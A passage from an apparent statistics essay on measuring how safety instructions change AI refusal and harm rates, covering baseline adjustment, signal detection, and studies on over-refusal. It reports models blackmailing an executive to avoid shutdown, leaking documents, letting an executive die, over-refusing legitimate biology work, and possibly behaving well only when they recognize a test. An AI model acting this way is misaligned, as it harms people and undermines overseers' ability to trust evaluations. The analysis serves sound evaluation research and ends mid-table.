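Adjusting for baseline is for the narrower question of whether training changes a model's response to the instruction apart from changing its baseline. The robot study's explanation, that a safety reminder works only if the model has had safety training, is a claim of this kind. Testing it requires comparing trained and untrained models with the same true baseline, after correcting for noise.

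Even then, the matched models may be unusual. Pearl discusses a well-known case in which low-birth-weight babies of smokers had a lower death rate than low-birth-weight babies of non-smokers. When a non-smoker's baby is very small, the cause is more likely to be something other than smoking, and often something more dangerous, so the lower death rate does not mean that smoking protected the babies. Similarly, an untrained model that refuses 75% of harmful requests probably does so for some other reason. Its pretraining data may contain many refusals, or the judge may count its confused answers as refusals. That other reason could cause a difference between this model and a trained one with the same baseline.

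To isolate the effect of safety training on a model's response to the instruction, researchers need the same base model with and without the training, preferably several such pairs. They can then compare the gain from the instruction between the two models in each pair.

### What researchers can randomize

Random assignment makes the expected baseline gap zero, so the extra term in the formula averages to zero and both analyses are unbiased. A gap can still arise by chance in any one trial. *Bias, precision and statistical power of analysis of covariance*, a simulation study of randomized trials, reports a general consensus that an adjusted analysis should take precedence.

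Vickers and Altman (2001), in *Analysing controlled trials with baseline and follow up measurements*, illustrate this with 52 patients who had shoulder pain and received either real or sham acupuncture. Higher scores meant less pain and better function, and the acupuncture group happened to start with better scores. The fitted equation was

follow-up = 24 + 0.71 × baseline + 12.7 × group,

where group is 1 for acupuncture and 0 for sham treatment. With a slope of 0.71, each point of head start makes a comparison of follow-up scores overstate the benefit by 0.71 points and a comparison of gains understate it by 0.29. Adjustment removes both errors and estimates the benefit at 12.7 points.

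Adjustment also requires fewer patients. If baseline and follow-up have equal variances and correlate at r, the number needed is proportional to

- 1 for comparing follow-up scores,
- 2(1 - r) for comparing gains,
- 1 - r² for adjusting for baseline.

In an example from Vickers and Altman, where the correlation r between baseline and follow-up scores is 0.6, a trial needs 85 patients if it ignores the baseline, 68 if it compares gains and 54 if it adjusts for baseline. If r were 0.9, comparing gains would need 17 patients, almost as few as the 16 for adjustment. If r were 0.3, comparing gains would need 119, more than ignoring the baseline. *Covariate adjustment in cluster randomised trials*, a guide to trials that assign whole groups of people, says that adjusting for baseline almost always improves precision, whether researchers analyze follow-up scores or gains.

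Researchers can't randomly assign finished models to a developer or a training history. A developer could train copies of one base model in different ways, but outsiders usually have to compare models that differ in many respects. Senn distinguishes the effect of a dining hall from the effect of the diet served there, but the data can't separate the two if each diet is available in only one hall. In the same way, if all the safety-trained models come from one company and all the models without safety training come from another, any difference could come from something else about the companies, even if researchers test ten models from each.

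Researchers can, however, randomize prompts and runs. For example, they might give a model 400 harmful requests and add the safety instruction to a random 200. The two sets then have the same baseline on average, and researchers can also adjust for the model's earlier answers to the same requests. All wordings of one request should go to the same condition, for the same reason that some trials assign whole schools or clinics.

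If every request can run in both conditions, the set doesn't need to be split. Randomizing the order of the runs is still worthwhile, because a commercial service may change during testing. These steps give an unbiased estimate of the instruction's effect on each model, but they don't explain why the effect is larger for one model than for another, since nobody randomized the models' training.

### Whether to score change at all

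Cronbach and Furby argued that gain scores seldom help, even after careful correction, and that researchers should usually frame their questions differently. To compare treatments in a randomized experiment, they would analyze follow-up scores and adjust for everything known beforehand that helps predict them. If the regression slopes differ between treatments, they would report each treatment's regression line, because the treatment difference then depends on the baseline and no single number describes it.

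They were most pessimistic about groups that existed before the study, writing that researchers can describe the line for each group but cannot "compare treatment effects." That warning concerns studies that give different groups different treatments, which makes the effect of the treatment impossible to separate from the effect of the group. It applies less strongly when every model is tested both with and without the same instruction.

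Cronbach and Furby also object that the same test may measure different abilities at different times, which is harder to avoid. In studies of people learning a physical task, early scores depended partly on how quickly they understood the instructions. Cronbach and Furby suggest that bright people soon had nothing left to gain from understanding the task better, while slower learners were still improving. Intelligence could then be negatively related to later gains even though it helped. A model's refusal rate may also measure different things once a safety instruction is added. Without the instruction, it mostly reflects what the model learned in training. Adding the instruction makes it also reflect how well the model follows instructions, so a gain combines the two.

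Critics had also long argued that gains are inherently unreliable, since subtracting one noisy score from another adds their errors together. If baseline and follow-up are equally variable, both have reliability R, and their errors are independent, then

reliability of gain = (R - r) / (1 - r),

where r is again the correlation between baseline and follow-up. With R at 0.9 and r at 0.8, the reliability of the gain is only 0.5. The course notes *Critique of Difference Scores* describe the extreme case, in which true scores stay the same, the difference consists entirely of error, and its reliability is zero.

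Rogosa and Willett replied in 1983. Harvard Graduate School of Education's *Selected Papers on the Measurement of Change* describes their article as disputing the "standard myth" that difference scores are always unreliable, with an algebraic argument and a worked example. The formula supports their point. When people change by very different amounts, r falls. If R is still 0.9 and r is 0.5, the gain has a reliability of 0.8. Gains are unreliable when everyone changes by about the same amount, because there are then few true differences to detect.

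The reliability of the gains from a safety instruction therefore helps show whether models respond to it differently. If the instruction raises every model's refusal rate by exactly 10 points, the gains have a reliability of zero, but their average is still a good estimate of the benefit. The low reliability means only that there is no evidence in the data that the instruction works better on some models than on others. By contrast, the chain-of-thought gains that Ariel and colleagues measured were highly reliable, so those models did respond differently.

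Repeated runs make true differences easier to detect. If the errors are independent from run to run, averaging four runs in each condition raises a gain's reliability from 0.5 to 0.8. But removing all the noise would not resolve Lord's paradox. Two groups that start at different levels could still have equal average gains and unequal adjusted gains.

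## Refusing harmful and harmless requests: a moved threshold or better judgment

A safety instruction can raise a model's refusal rate on harmful requests in two ways. The model may get better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, or it may refuse more requests of both kinds, as medgemma-4b-it did in the robot study. A test that uses only harmful requests can't show which of these happened. It can also make the same change look much larger in one model than in another, depending on each model's initial refusal rate.

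### Sensitivity and threshold

Signal detection theory, which psychologists first used to study perception, distinguishes a moved threshold from better judgment. It assumes that each request has some level of apparent harmfulness for a given model, and that the model refuses when this level exceeds a threshold. Harmful requests have higher levels on average than harmless ones, but the levels overlap, so the model answers some harmful requests and refuses some harmless ones. In the simplest version, the levels for the two groups follow bell curves with the same standard deviation.

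Let H be the refusal rate on harmful requests and F the refusal rate on harmless ones. The inverse normal function, z, converts a rate into standard deviations: z is 0 for 50%, 1 for 84% and -1 for 16%. Then

sensitivity = z(H) - z(F)

threshold = -(z(H) + z(F))/2.

Sensitivity here is the distance between the centers of the two curves, which is unrelated to a judge's sensitivity. The threshold is measured from the midpoint between the centers, and a lower threshold means more refusals. Moving only the threshold makes H and F rise or fall together, while improving sensitivity can raise H and lower F.

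Suppose a safety instruction lowers the threshold of two invented models by 0.5 and leaves their sensitivity at 1.5.

| | Model A before | Model A after | Model B before | Model B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests refused (H) | 50% | 69% | 95% | 98% |
| Harmless requests refused (F) | 7% | 16% | 56% | 74% |
| z(H) | 0.00 | 0.50 | 1.64 | 2.14 |
| z(F) | -1.50 | -1.00 | 0.14 | 0.64 |
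| Sensitivity | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Threshold | 0.75 | 0.25 | -0.89 | -1.39 |

Neither model got better at judging requests. But the refusal rate on harmful requests rises by 19 points in A and only 3 in B, so a researcher who tested only these would conclude that the instruction works far better on the less safe model. On harmless requests, the refusal rate rises by 9 points in A and 18 in B. Across both sets of requests, the change looks like a safety gain in A and mostly like over-refusal in B.

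Measuring the change in log-odds doesn't solve this. The log-odds of refusing a harmful request rise by 0.81 in A and 1.18 in B, so B now seems more affected. Equal steps in z are nearly equal steps in log-odds when the refusal rate is around 50%, but not when it is near 0% or 100%.

The same shift also has very different costs. If 1% of requests are harmful, preventing one more harmful answer requires about 48 extra refusals of harmless requests in A and about 530 in B. (This assumes that the harmless requests all resemble those in the test, which researchers usually choose because they sound risky. Ordinary questions would cause fewer refusals.)

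### Seventeen models and a blank image

Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models*, applied this method to a change with no safety content. Vision-language models accept images as well as text, so the researchers sent each request once as text alone and once with a plain white image attached. They tested 17 open-weight models, five of them with reasoning mode both on and off, for 22 settings in total.

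The requests came from OR-Bench, a benchmark for over-refusal. The harmless set has 1,319 requests that sound risky, such as one about creating a convincing online persona for a harmless prank, and the harmful set has 655. No request mentions an image. Another open model, Gemma-4-31B, labeled each response as a direct refusal, an indirect refusal or an answer, and both kinds of refusal counted as refusals.

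The image clearly moved the threshold in 17 of the 22 settings (the 95% interval for the shift excluded zero), making ten stricter and seven looser. The table shows seven of the 22 settings, and a positive shift means more refusals.

| Setting | Harmful refused | Harmless refused | Threshold shift | Change in sensitivity | Paired log-odds, harmful | Paired log-odds, harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
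| Gemma-3-12B | 76.9% to 92.5% | 4.5% to 15.6% | +0.69 | +0.02 | +3.16 | +2.70 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B-Instruct | 90.1% to 96.8% | 40.0% to 74.1% | +0.73 | -0.34 | +1.65 | +2.47 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct | 96.9% to 98.5% | 50.3% to 77.6% | +0.52 | -0.47 | +1.35 | +2.83 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | 97.5% to 93.4% | 50.8% to 27.8% | -0.54 | +0.11 | -1.98 | -2.15 |
| Pixtral-12B | 48.2% to 23.8% | 3.6% to 4.2% | -0.29 | -0.75 | -1.95 | +0.22 |
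| LLaVA-1.5-7B-Clean | 61.8% to 29.3% | 20.9% to 4.8% | -0.85 | +0.01 | -2.63 | -2.17 |
| MiMo-VL-7B-RL, reasoning on | 90.7% to 71.0% | 22.9% to 3.0% | -0.95 | +0.36 | -3.63 | -4.05 |

Gemma-3-12B and Qwen3-VL-2B-Instruct behave much like the invented models A and B. Their thresholds moved by almost the same amount, but Gemma's refusal rate rose 16 points on harmful requests and 11 on harmless ones, while Qwen's rose 7 points on harmful requests and 34 on harmless ones.

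The paired log-odds check the result without assuming bell curves. Let a be the number of requests that changed from answered to refused when the image was added, and b the number that changed from refused to answered. The paired log-odds are the logarithm of (a + 0.5)/(b + 0.5). For Qwen3-VL-2B-Instruct on harmless requests, the printed figures imply that about 490 requests changed to refused and 40 to answered, which gives +2.47. This is larger than the change in the log-odds of the overall rate, 1.46, because the paired log-odds exclude requests whose outcome stayed the same. The paired log-odds were clear on both request sets in 14 settings, and in all 14 the two sets moved in the same direction, as expected if the threshold moved.

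Noise explains little of this. A second judge agreed with the first on 95.3% of answers, and the two judges' threshold shifts correlated at 0.99. When Zhang and colleagues repeated the test in 15 settings with a clear shift, the shift changed by 0.05 or less in 14 of them and by 0.08 in the other.

The baseline also can't explain the direction of the shift. The Instruct and Thinking versions of Qwen3-VL-8B started with nearly identical refusal rates on both sets, but with the image attached, one refused 77.6% of the harmless requests and the other 27.8%. Across all 22 settings, a more lenient starting threshold had almost no correlation with a larger shift toward refusal (0.09, with a 95% interval of about -0.34 to 0.50).

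Percentage points can still create the familiar pattern in which less safe settings seem to gain most. Among the ten settings that became stricter, the starting refusal rate on harmful requests correlates at -0.76 with its own rise. On the threshold scale, the correlation between leniency and shift in those ten settings is only 0.39, and its interval includes zero.

In some models, the image changed sensitivity as well as the threshold. Pixtral-12B refused half as many harmful requests but slightly more harmless ones, so its sensitivity dropped by 0.75. If its threshold had moved by the same 0.29 but its sensitivity had not changed, it would have refused about 37% of the harmful requests and 2% of the harmless ones. Sensitivity changed clearly in 11 of the 22 settings, and the threshold in 17. However, threshold changes are easier to detect because sensitivity is the difference between z(H)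 and z(F), which has twice the standard error of their average, on which the threshold is based.

In control tests, Zhang and colleagues also found that photographs shifted the threshold about as much as the blank image in most settings. Neutral text of the same length failed to reproduce the shift in 11 of the 15 settings where it was clear. They recommend comparing any image-based attack against a blank image before attributing its effect to the image's content.

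### Seventy-two system prompts

Safety instructions usually go into the system prompt, the standing instructions an operator gives a model. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, tested 72 system prompts on 13 models. The prompts covered eight types of instruction, such as to refuse unsafe requests, to answer directly, or to ask about unclear requests. Each type had three levels of detail, with three wordings per level.

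All 13 models had a lower threshold with prompts about refusing (0.30 on average) than with prompts about answering directly (0.55). More detailed prompts also lowered the threshold, from 0.51 to 0.36, but average sensitivity stayed between 2.35 and 2.41. So when a more detailed safety prompt increases refusals of harmful requests, most of the increase probably comes from a greater willingness to refuse.

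After accounting for the model and the level of detail, the type of prompt explained 29% of the remaining variance in thresholds but only 8% of that in sensitivity. Part of that gap reflects the larger error in sensitivity. In the original units, average sensitivity ranged from 2.25 to 2.46 across the prompt types compared. This difference of 0.21 moves z(H) and z(F) by about 0.1 each in opposite directions, whereas the difference in thresholds moves both by 0.25. The effect on the threshold is still two or three times as large as the effect on sensitivity.

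The models differed far more, with sensitivities from 0.98 for a DeepSeek model to 4.08 for Gemini-3.1-Pro. However, these figures are not directly comparable, because sensitivity depends on how hard it is to tell the harmful requests from the harmless ones, and Gupta and Tanwisuth tested the ten open models on 850 requests but the three proprietary ones on only 28 to 30.

### Refusals of legitimate biology

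Models also differ greatly in how much room they have to over-refuse. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models that were current in May 2026 on 141 protein-design requests. The requests come in groups of three that share a task but involve different proteins: an ordinary human protein in the benign version, one from a dangerous pathogen in the borderline version, and a toxin or a protein from an organism under special controls in the dual-use version. Each model answered every request five times, and a panel of language models judged the answers.

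Refusal rates on the benign requests ranged from 0% to 91.5%. An instruction that made every model refuse more would block no measurable share of legitimate work in some models and nearly all of it in others.

The paper uses Youden's J (H - F) to measure how well a model separates the two kinds of request. Here, J is the dual-use refusal rate minus the benign refusal rate. The last two columns below are calculated from the printed rates with the signal detection formulas. Because rates of 0% or 100% have no finite z, the calculation uses the standard correction for them, which adds 0.5 to the number of refusals and 1 to the number of answers.

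| Model | All requests refused | Benign refused | Dual-use refused | J | Sensitivity | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 94.6% | 91.5% | 95.3% | 0.04 | 0.3 | -1.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.9% | 76.6% | 100% | 0.23 | 2.1 | -1.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 75.0% | 32.9% | 100% | 0.67 | 3.3 | -1.2 |
| GPT-5.5 | 65.8% | 57.9% | 87.7% | 0.30 | 1.0 | -0.7 |
| Grok 4.20 | 46.3% | 3.0% | 81.7% | 0.79 | 2.8 | 0.5 |
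| GLM-5 | 3.3% | 0.4% | 8.9% | 0.09 | 1.2 | 1.9 |

Overall refusal rate can be a misleading measure of safety. Kimi K2.6 had the highest rate, but it refused benign requests almost as often as dual-use ones. Grok 4.20 refused half as many requests overall and was much better at telling the two kinds apart.

Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, point out that subtracting one rate from the other, as J does, still mixes sensitivity with the threshold. GPT-5.5 has a much higher J than GLM-5, but GLM-5 has slightly higher sensitivity and a threshold so high that it rarely refused anything. Their order on sensitivity is uncertain because GLM-5's benign rate rests on about one refusal. Grok also has a higher J than Opus 4.5 but lower sensitivity. That sensitivity order is uncertain too, because Opus refused every dual-use request and its sensitivity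 depends on the correction. Repeated answers to one request are not independent, and counting 47 requests instead of 235 answers gives sensitivities of 2.7 for Opus and 2.6 for Grok.

The ceiling matters even more when comparing versions of a model. From Opus 4.5 to 4.7, refusals of benign requests rose from 32.9% to 76.6%, and J fell by 65%. Weidener and colleagues conclude that the newer model discriminates worse. But both versions refused every dual-use request, so a lower threshold for refusing, with unchanged judgment, would have produced the same drop in J. The borderline requests can't distinguish these explanations either, because the Claude models already refused all of them in seven of the eight task types. The extra refusals hurt researchers with legitimate requests either way, but testing whether judgment got worse would require harmful requests that the older version sometimes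 answered.

Some of these refusals may also come from outside the model. Of the Claude models' refusals, 99.8% cited safety policy, which Weidener and colleagues took to suggest a few standard refusal templates, possibly applied by a filter. When they tried four other system prompts on a subset of the requests, refusal rates varied by at most 6.7 percentage points for the two Claude models tested and by 27 to 87 points for the other three models. A model behind a filter can therefore seem unresponsive to an instruction because the instruction doesn't reach the filter.

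### The same prompts with and without safety training

A small class experiment tested the same three system prompts on DeepSeek-R1-Qwen3-8B, a reasoning model with little safety training, and RealSafe-R1-8B, a related model with additional safety training. The first prompt was a few sentences asking for helpful, honest and harmless answers, the second was a list of eight principles, and the third was thirty lines of rules. Each model ran with every combination of the three and with no system prompt. The test used 200 harmful requests from OR-Bench, 50 harmless requests that sound very risky, and 150 harmless requests that sound less risky. The experimenter ran it three times with new samples.

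Every prompt greatly increased the first model's refusals of harmful requests, in some cases to within 5% of the safety-trained model's rate. In those cases, it still refused only about half as many of the risky-sounding harmless requests as the safety-trained model did, and a fifth to a tenth as many of the milder ones. A difference in threshold alone can't explain why the two models refused harmful requests at similar rates while the prompted model refused far fewer harmless ones, so the prompted model seems to have been better at telling harmful from harmless on these requests.

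The prompts had much less effect on over-refusal in the safety-trained model, but this doesn't show that safety training makes a model less responsive to instructions. The model refused 98% to 100% of the risky-sounding harmless requests. If it started at 98%, lowering its threshold by 0.5 would raise that rate only to 99.5%, which is less than one extra refusal in 50 requests. The ceiling would therefore hide a shift as large as the one in models A and B.

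The two models also had different base models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, so the difference between them can't be attributed to safety training alone. Over-refusal rates varied a lot between runs, and with only three runs per condition, the experimenter did no significance tests.

### When the two curves have different widths

The formulas for sensitivity and threshold assume that apparent harmfulness varies as much among harmful requests as among harmless ones. If a test mixes blatantly harmful requests with subtle ones, the curve for harmful requests may be wider. Moving the threshold then changes the measured sensitivity, even though the curves haven't changed.

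To see how, imagine lowering a model's threshold step by step and plotting z(H) against z(F). With equal widths, the points lie on a line with slope 1. With unequal widths, the slope, s, is the standard deviation of the harmless curve divided by that of the harmful one. Suppose s is 0.6 and the line is

z(H) = 1.5 + 0.6 × z(F).

When the model refuses 7% of harmless requests, it refuses 73% of harmful ones, which gives a sensitivity of 2.1. If an instruction lowers the threshold until the model refuses 50% of harmless requests, it refuses 93% of harmful ones, and its sensitivity falls to 1.5. Only the threshold moved, but the lower sensitivity makes the model's judgment seem worse. Two models with the same curves but different baselines would also appear to differ in sensitivity.

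Slopes this low occur in language models, at least on other tasks. Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, measured how well three small models' confidence separated correct from wrong answers to factual questions. The slopes ranged from 0.52 to 0.84 and were lower in the two models trained to follow instructions. If refusals behave similarly, a moved threshold could explain some of the changes in the blank-image study. The sensitivity of MiMo-VL-7B-RL with reasoning on seemed to improve by 0.36, but a moved threshold would account for the whole improvement if the slope were about 0.68.

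When the slope is known, a corrected sensitivity is

√(2/(1 + s²)) × (z(H) - s × z(F)).

In the example with a slope of 0.6, this gives 1.8 both before and after the instruction. (Cacioli's printed version multiplies z(H) by s instead, which is right only if s is the inverse ratio.)

A single pair of refusal rates isn't enough to estimate the slope. Stanislaw and Todorov say that estimating it requires graded ratings rather than yes-or-no responses. For a language model, researchers could run each request many times and use the share of refusals as its rating. They should keep the temperature fixed when comparing conditions, because Cacioli found that changing it affected both threshold and sensitivity.

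### More than one kind of harmfulness

The theory also assumes that a model ranks all requests on a single scale of harmfulness. RefusalBench gives reasons to doubt this. On benign human proteins, the Claude models refused 84% of requests to design enzymes but only 10% of requests to predict structures, so the type of task mattered as well as the danger of the protein. DeepSeek R1's refusals were negatively correlated with theirs (-0.23 to -0.33), meaning it tended to refuse different requests, so moving a shared threshold could not make those models agree.

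Sensitivity then depends on which requests count as harmful. Weidener and colleagues also wrote 15 requests with an explicitly harmful aim, which any safe model should refuse. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview refused 96% of these but only 17% of the dual-use requests, while GPT-5.4 Mini refused 11% of the explicit requests and 42% of the dual-use ones. Gemini therefore has a far higher J when the explicit requests are the harmful set, but GPT-5.4 Mini has a higher J when the dual-use requests are. The dual-use requests are also a doubtful standard, since they describe legitimate research. One asks for a protein that binds to a bacterial toxin, and refusing it counts as a success.

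An instruction may lower the refusal threshold for one topic but not others. If a test contains many requests on that topic, the model will seem to respond strongly to the instruction, so researchers should report the shift for each category of request as well as the overall shift.

Models can also respond to a request without fully answering or refusing it. On dual-use requests, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview gave partial help with caveats 64% of the time. In Gupta and Tanwisuth's study, prompts about unclear requests raised the share of responses that asked a question from 32% to 47%. The study's sensitivity formula counts asking a question in response to a harmful request as a failure to refuse. Responses between refusal and compliance are also hard to classify. A human rater labeled 27 responses as safe help, such as declining part of a request and offering an alternative, but the automated judge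 agreed on only five, labeling 15 of the others as compliance and six as refusals. If an instruction makes one model refuse outright and another offer safe alternatives, the first will show a larger gain in refusal rate even if both prevent the same amount of harm.

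## One safety instruction, many models: a full analysis

A study published in May 2026 used staged workplace scenarios to test one safety instruction, not to jeopardize human safety, on 22 models from nine developers. In the main scenario, the model manages email at a fictional company. It learns from the messages that an executive plans to shut it down that day and is having an affair. The harm rate is the share of runs in which the model uses the affair for blackmail. The researchers ran each condition 100 times, and GPT-4o judged the responses.

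The instruction cut GPT-4.1's blackmail rate from 91% to 9% but left DeepSeek Chat's about the same. The researchers classified models like GPT-4.1 as "instruction-responsive" and models like DeepSeek Chat as "instruction-resistant". Five other models (Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5) blackmailed in at most 1% of runs under every condition.

### An interval for each rate

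Many evaluations of language models report rates without any measure of uncertainty. *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for comparing models, says that reviewers increasingly ask for error bars but most authors have not calculated them. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) says the usual practice is either to report no uncertainty or to run statistics directly on a judge's raw scores.

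The usual 95% interval is the observed rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, which blackmailed in 99 of 100 baseline runs, this gives 97% to 101%. At 0% or 100%, the standard error is zero and the interval shrinks to a single point. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated thousands of small evaluations and found that these intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time with 100 questions. They recommend Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval, which includes every true rate p that satisfies

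(observed rate - p)² ≤ 1.96² × p(1 - p)/n.

The Wilson interval calculates the standard error from the candidate rate p instead of the observed rate, so the standard error isn't zero when the observed rate is 0% or 100%. For Gemini's baseline, the interval is 94.6% to 99.8%.

The next table gives Wilson intervals for six models with high baselines. The gain is the fall in the blackmail rate.

| Model | Without instruction | With instruction | Gain in points | Gain in log-odds |
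|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 91% (84 to 95) | 9% (5 to 16) | 82 (72 to 88) | 4.6 (3.7 to 5.6) |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 95% (89 to 98) | 10% (6 to 17) | 85 (75 to 90) | 5.1 (4.0 to 6.3) |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% (95 to 99.8) | 64% (54 to 73) | 35 (25 to 45) | 4.0 (2.0 to 6.0) |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 94% (88 to 97) | 73% (64 to 81) | 21 (11 to 31) | 1.8 (0.8 to 2.7) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99% (95 to 99.8) | 85% (77 to 91) | 14 (7 to 22) | 2.9 (0.8 to 4.9) |
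| DeepSeek Chat | 72% (63 to 80) | 74% (65 to 82) | -2 (-14 to 10) | -0.1 (-0.7 to 0.5) |

The intervals for gains in points combine the Wilson limits of the two rates. For log-odds, the standard error of a gain is the square root of the sum of 1/count over four counts: the runs with and without blackmail in each condition. For Gemini that is

√(1/99 + 1/1 + 1/85 + 1/15) = 1.04.

These intervals cover only chance variation between runs. Futurism reported that GPT-4.1 blackmailed in 80% of 100 samples in Anthropic's original 2025 study, on which the scenarios are based, compared with 91% in the later study. A gap that large would arise by chance only about 3% of the time, so the setup may also have changed, such as the software, the judge or the model behind the commercial service.

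### Gemini's 14 points

The researchers classed Gemini 2.5 Flash as instruction-resistant because its blackmail rate fell only from 99% to 85%. In log-odds, that change is about -2.9, larger than V3.2's and far larger than DeepSeek Chat's. The gains for Gemini and DeepSeek Chat differ by 3.0, with an interval of 0.8 to 5.1, so the two probably don't belong in the same group.

But the size of Gemini's gain is very uncertain because it depends on a single baseline run without blackmail. If there had been three such runs, the gain would have been 1.7 instead of 2.9. Fortune (2025) reports a 96% baseline for Gemini in the original study, which would make the gain only 1.4. The data are consistent with both a weak response and one as strong as GPT-4.1's.

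The label doesn't fit the drop in percentage points either. An earlier round of the same project tested smaller models, and the instruction lowered blackmail from 28% to 15% in Gemma 3 12B and from 18% to 8% in Ministral 8B. The researchers called both models responsive, although their drops of 13 and 10 points were smaller than Gemini's 14. The labels match relative reductions better, which were 46% for Gemma and 56% for Ministral but only 14% for Gemini, though they also reflect how the models responded to other instructions. Someone choosing a model to run a real email account would reject Gemini however the reduction is measured, since it still blackmailed in 85% of runs.

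The scale also affects comparisons within one model. The researchers tested V4 Pro in two other scenarios, one about leaking confidential documents and one in which the model can let an executive die by canceling an emergency call. They concluded that the instruction had a dramatic effect in those two scenarios but barely any effect on blackmail.

| Scenario for V4 Pro | Without instruction | With instruction | Gain in points | Gain in log-odds |
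|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaking | 54% | 12% | 42 | 2.2 |
| Letting the executive die | 91% | 10% to 13% | 78 to 81 | 4.2 to 4.5 |
| Blackmail | 99% | 64% | 35 | 4.0 |

Measured in log-odds, the instruction reduced blackmail almost as much as it reduced harm in the emergency scenario, and it reduced leaking the least. The difference between blackmail and leaking could be due to chance, again because only one baseline run was harmless. The conclusion that the instruction hardly works against blackmail therefore holds only if we measure its effect by how many harmful runs remain.

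### Two models that start alike

DeepSeek V4 Flash and V3.2 are the study's best evidence that models really respond differently to the instruction. Without it, V4 Flash blackmailed in 95% of runs and V3.2 in 94%. With it, those rates fell to 10% and 73%. The drop was 64 points larger for V4 Flash, with an interval of 52 to 76.

None of the baseline artifacts can explain this gap. The baselines are one point apart, so subtracting them hardly affects the comparison, and regression to the mean would move both models by about the same amount. Both follow-up rates are too far from 0% and 100% for a floor or ceiling to have produced the gap. Rescaling can't remove it either, because two models that start at nearly the same rate and end at very different rates have changed by different amounts on any scale. Errors by the judge, GPT-4o, could explain the gap only if GPT-4o missed most of V4 Flash's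 blackmail under the instruction or wrongly flagged most of V3.2's harmless runs.

The pair also shows that, even if the gain does depend on the baseline, two models with the same baseline can differ in gain by 64 points for other reasons. The researchers suggest that DeepSeek's newer models follow explicit safety instructions better but behave worse without them. That is plausible, but the comparison used only one wording of the instruction, and V4 Flash may respond well to that wording in particular.

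### What zero in 100 runs allows

If a model's true harm rate is p, the chance of seeing no harm in 100 runs is (1 - p)¹⁰⁰. That chance falls to 5% when p is 3.0%, so a result of zero rules out rates above about 3% with 95% confidence. For other numbers of runs, the limit is roughly 3/n. (The Wilson interval reaches 3.7% because it allows for error in both directions.)

The five safest models may therefore still have harm rates of 1% or 2%. A model with a true rate of 1% would show no blackmail in 37% of tests of this size. Its scores with and without the safety instruction could both be zero whether the instruction eliminated that remaining 1% or did nothing, so we can learn almost nothing from these scores about whether the instruction works on these models.

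Including models with baselines of zero in a correlation makes them look informative. Across the six models with high baselines, the correlation between the baseline harm rate and the gain in points is 0.37, with an interval of -0.63 to 0.91. Adding five such models, whose gains are also zero, raises the correlation to 0.66, with an interval of 0.10 to 0.90. The result becomes statistically significant only because the added models had no room to gain.

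A harmful instruction may be a better test for models at the floor, because they have plenty of room to get worse. The researchers tried one that called all strategies acceptable, including the use of personal information. Ministral's blackmail rate rose from 18% to 68%, a change of 2.3 in log-odds, while the five safest models stayed at 0% or 1%. Their behavior is reassuring, but it doesn't prove that they are less sensitive to the instruction. If a model's true rate were 0.1%, the same change in log-odds would raise it only to about 1%.

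A measure with more room to move can reveal changes that barely show in the harm rate. In the earlier round, the permissive instruction raised the blackmail rate of Phi-4, a Microsoft model, only from 0% to 1%, but it raised the share of runs in which Phi-4 considered using the affair as leverage from 23% to 56%. The researchers counted these runs by keyword search, a crude method, but the difference is about five standard errors, so the instruction clearly affected Phi-4's reasoning.

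A zero can also have different causes. Qwen 2.5 7B never blackmailed, which the researchers first attributed to limited ability. But in the other scenarios it leaked documents in 49% of runs and let the executive die in 11%, so its zero was specific to blackmail.

### Models that recognize the test

The most capable models may have scored zero because they recognized that the scenario was a test. Claude Sonnet 4.6's reasoning described it as one. A reader of the study suggested that this could also explain the low rates of the GPT models, whose reasoning the researchers could not see. The researchers replied that making the instructions look more like a real deployment would be a credible check.

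Even rare failures to recognize a test could matter. Suppose a model recognizes the test in 98% of runs and never blackmails in those runs, but blackmails in half of the rest. Its measured blackmail rate would be 1%, but its rate in real situations that don't look like tests could be close to 50%.

Training is another possible explanation. Anthropic says on its alignment blog that it has made substantial progress in reducing misbehavior in the original blackmail tests. Both explanations could be true, because a model could have learned better behavior and also recognize the test.

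Recognition could also affect the gains, because a line about human safety may make a model suspect a test. If so, part of V4 Flash's 85-point gain could disappear when the rest of the situation looks real. The study can't separate the effect of the instruction itself from the effect of suspecting a test.

### One scenario, many runs

One hundred runs of the blackmail scenario give a fairly precise rate for that scenario. They say much less about how well the instruction works in general, because it may have a larger effect in some scenarios than in others. Miller gives a formula that separates the two sources of error. With n scenarios and K runs of each scenario per condition,

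variance of the average gain = (ω² + σ₁²/K + σ₂²/K)/n,

where ω² is the variance of the true gain from one scenario to another, and σ₁² and σ₂² are the average variances from random decoding in the two conditions. Repeating a scenario reduces only the decoding terms.

Miller's examples assume that success rates are spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions and have a correlation of 0.5 between the two conditions. Each decoding variance is then 1/6. Miller puts ω² at 1/9, but these assumptions give 1/12 + 1/12 - 2 × 0.5 × 1/12, which is 1/12. The standard errors below use the corrected value.

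| Scenarios | Runs of each per condition | Total runs per condition | Standard error of the average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 29 points |
| 100 | 1 | 100 | 6.5 points |
| 100 | 2 | 200 | 5.0 points |
| 40 | 5 | 200 | 6.1 points |

Spreading a fixed number of runs across scenarios is much better than repeating one scenario. The exact figures depend on Miller's assumptions, but V4 Pro gained 35, 42 and about 80 points in three scenarios, so scenarios can differ a great deal.

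### A study of baseline dependence

A better study would start with a pilot, then test perhaps 30 models on 100 scenarios, running each scenario twice in each of four conditions.

| Stage | Runs per model | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
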